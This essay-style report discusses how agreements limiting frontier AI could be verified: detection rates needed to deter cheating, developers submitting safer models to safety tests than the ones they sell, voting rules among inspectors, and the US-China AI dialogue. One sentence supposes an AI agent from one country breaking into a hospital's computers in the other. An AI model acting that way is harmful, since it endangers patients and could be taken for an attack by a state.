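A developer can stay within a limit on training runs and still build better models by finding more efficient training methods. If A discovers how to train an equally good model with half the operations, it can stay within the limit and still get the model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations a year earlier. Restrictions on such discoveries are much harder to verify than restrictions on chips, because an idea can come from a few people and modest experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify them, and warns that publishing verification methods could also help people evade them.

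A promise about internal use, such as not using an unreleased model to speed up the developer's own research, is also hard to check. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, the work could be hidden among thousands of ordinary tasks, and inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the model's weights, the numbers that define it, from leaving one data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre.

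Rivals might instead agree to release a model only if it passes certain safety tests. A developer could cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it sells. Secure hardware could eventually confirm that the two are the same without revealing the weights, but current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. The tests are also immature, so a dangerous model may pass even if the inspector reports the results accurately.

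The limit on training has the same problem. Inspectors can establish that A used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but Baker and colleagues leave open whether staying below that number makes anyone safer.

### How quickly must inspectors confirm a breach?

In the earlier ceasefire example, where cheating gained an army 2 points a month, inspectors needed a monthly detection probability of about 0.22. If that probability stays constant, they take an average of 1/0.22, or about 4.5, months to confirm a continuing violation.

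A secret lead in AI could be worth much more than a hidden gun, because a better model can win customers and speed up the next round of research. If cheating gains a developer 6 points a month and nothing else changes, the required monthly probability of confirming a breach triples to about 0.67, so the average time to confirm one must fall to 1.5 months. If the gain exceeds 9 points a month, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

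These figures are only illustrative, but AI moves on a similar timescale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Inspectors who took 4.5 months would typically confirm a breach after the lead had changed more than once. An average of 1.5 months would just fit within seven weeks, but about one breach in nine would still be unconfirmed after two months. By comparison, the Congolese mechanism took ten months to start its first joint inspection.

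Epoch AI's figure describes companies that were all racing, so it doesn't show how long a cheat's lead would last under a limit. Rivals who kept their promises would not overtake the cheat, so its lead might last until somebody discovered the cheating. But in the model the cheat gains immediately, whereas a secret training run usually brings a benefit only when it is finished.

Several imperfect methods combined could reach the required level. Three methods that each catch 31% of breaches a month would together catch about 67% if they fail independently. A government that controls the company could lower that rate by silencing informants, coaching interviewees and tampering with sensors at the same time.

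The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Because there is less left to learn as the gap closes, a paused leader stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. But as computing power grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. Cooperation can last only while each country gains at least as much from the agreement as it loses to the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In one of Gan's examples, this holds until month 18.9. That number depends on the model's assumptions. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, so other economists should check both.

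With 10,000 hidden chips, the slow violation described above takes ten months, and inspectors need a 21% chance of detecting it each month to have a 90% chance of catching it before it finishes. With 20,000 chips, the run takes five months and the monthly chance must be 37%. With 40,000, it takes two and a half months and the chance must be 60%. A pause that lasts for years would therefore need better inspections each year, or a limit on new chips as well as on training.

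### Three or more developers

So far only A and B have had seats. If a third developer, C, joins and the majority decides, any two can outvote the third and clear each other. Even honest members could use a majority to send most of the inspectors to a competitor. A fixed quota of inspections for each company would prevent that.

Some bodies require every member except the accused to agree on a finding. With three developers, this rule works the same way as a majority vote, because both of the other members must agree either way. With five, it requires four votes instead of three, so one friendly company can shield a violator. A company that has invested in another, as Google has in Anthropic, would have a financial reason to do so. As members are added under this rule, the main danger becomes that an ally will protect a violator, rather than that rivals will convict an innocent company. Leaving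 the finding to an independent inspector, as the Bangladesh Accord did, avoids having to choose between these two risks.

More members also make the agreement less stable. Suppose each rival has a 2% chance of leaving each month, independently of the others, and the agreement ends when anyone leaves. The table shows how much detection is then needed to deter a developer that would gain 6 points by cheating.

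| Rivals who might leave | Chance that at least one leaves this month | Monthly detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.67 |
| One | 2% | 0.80 |
| Two | 4% | 0.94 |
| Three | 5.9% | More than 1, so detection alone cannot deter |

*All rows use c = 1, g = 6 and an original d of 0.9.*

A group of four could avoid this by letting the other three continue after a departure. But while they held back, the company that left and any developer that had never joined could catch up, hire their researchers and take their customers. If this cut the value of a month's compliance from 1 point to 0.8, the chance of detection needed would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, even if no member walked out. If the value fell below about 0.67 points, even certain detection would not make compliance worthwhile.

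Members could add a clause that suspends the limit when an outsider passes a stated level of capability. This would reassure them, but it would let one reckless outside company release every member from the limit. Belfield proposes making it harder to stay outside, through an agreement that lets states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. That could work while a few companies and their governments control the supply, but it cannot restrain a country that makes enough good chips of its own.

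### The dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between American companies would leave out Chinese developers, so a lasting limit would probably need both governments. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical.

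Neither statement set up inspections or a joint body to make findings. The channel could still reduce misunderstandings. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, a quick message might keep the victim from treating an accident as an attack. But each government would decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments first needed domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

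On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help each side judge the other's claims later. But the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out, so there is no restraint to verify yet.

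Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen.

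The most specific commitment concerns weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

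This promise would be harder to verify than a limit on training. A weapon's software could require an officer's approval during an inspection and drop the requirement the next day, with no change in the number of chips or the power they use. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would also satisfy the wording of the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless the rules clearly define which decisions humans must make.

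Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. If they wanted to add verification, a joint count of AI chips would be a more practical start than inspecting weapons. But on 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad, and China objected. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, though he thought China was probably many years behind. As China catches up, inspectors who track only foreign chips will miss a growing share of the total, and an accurate count will require access to Chinese factories.
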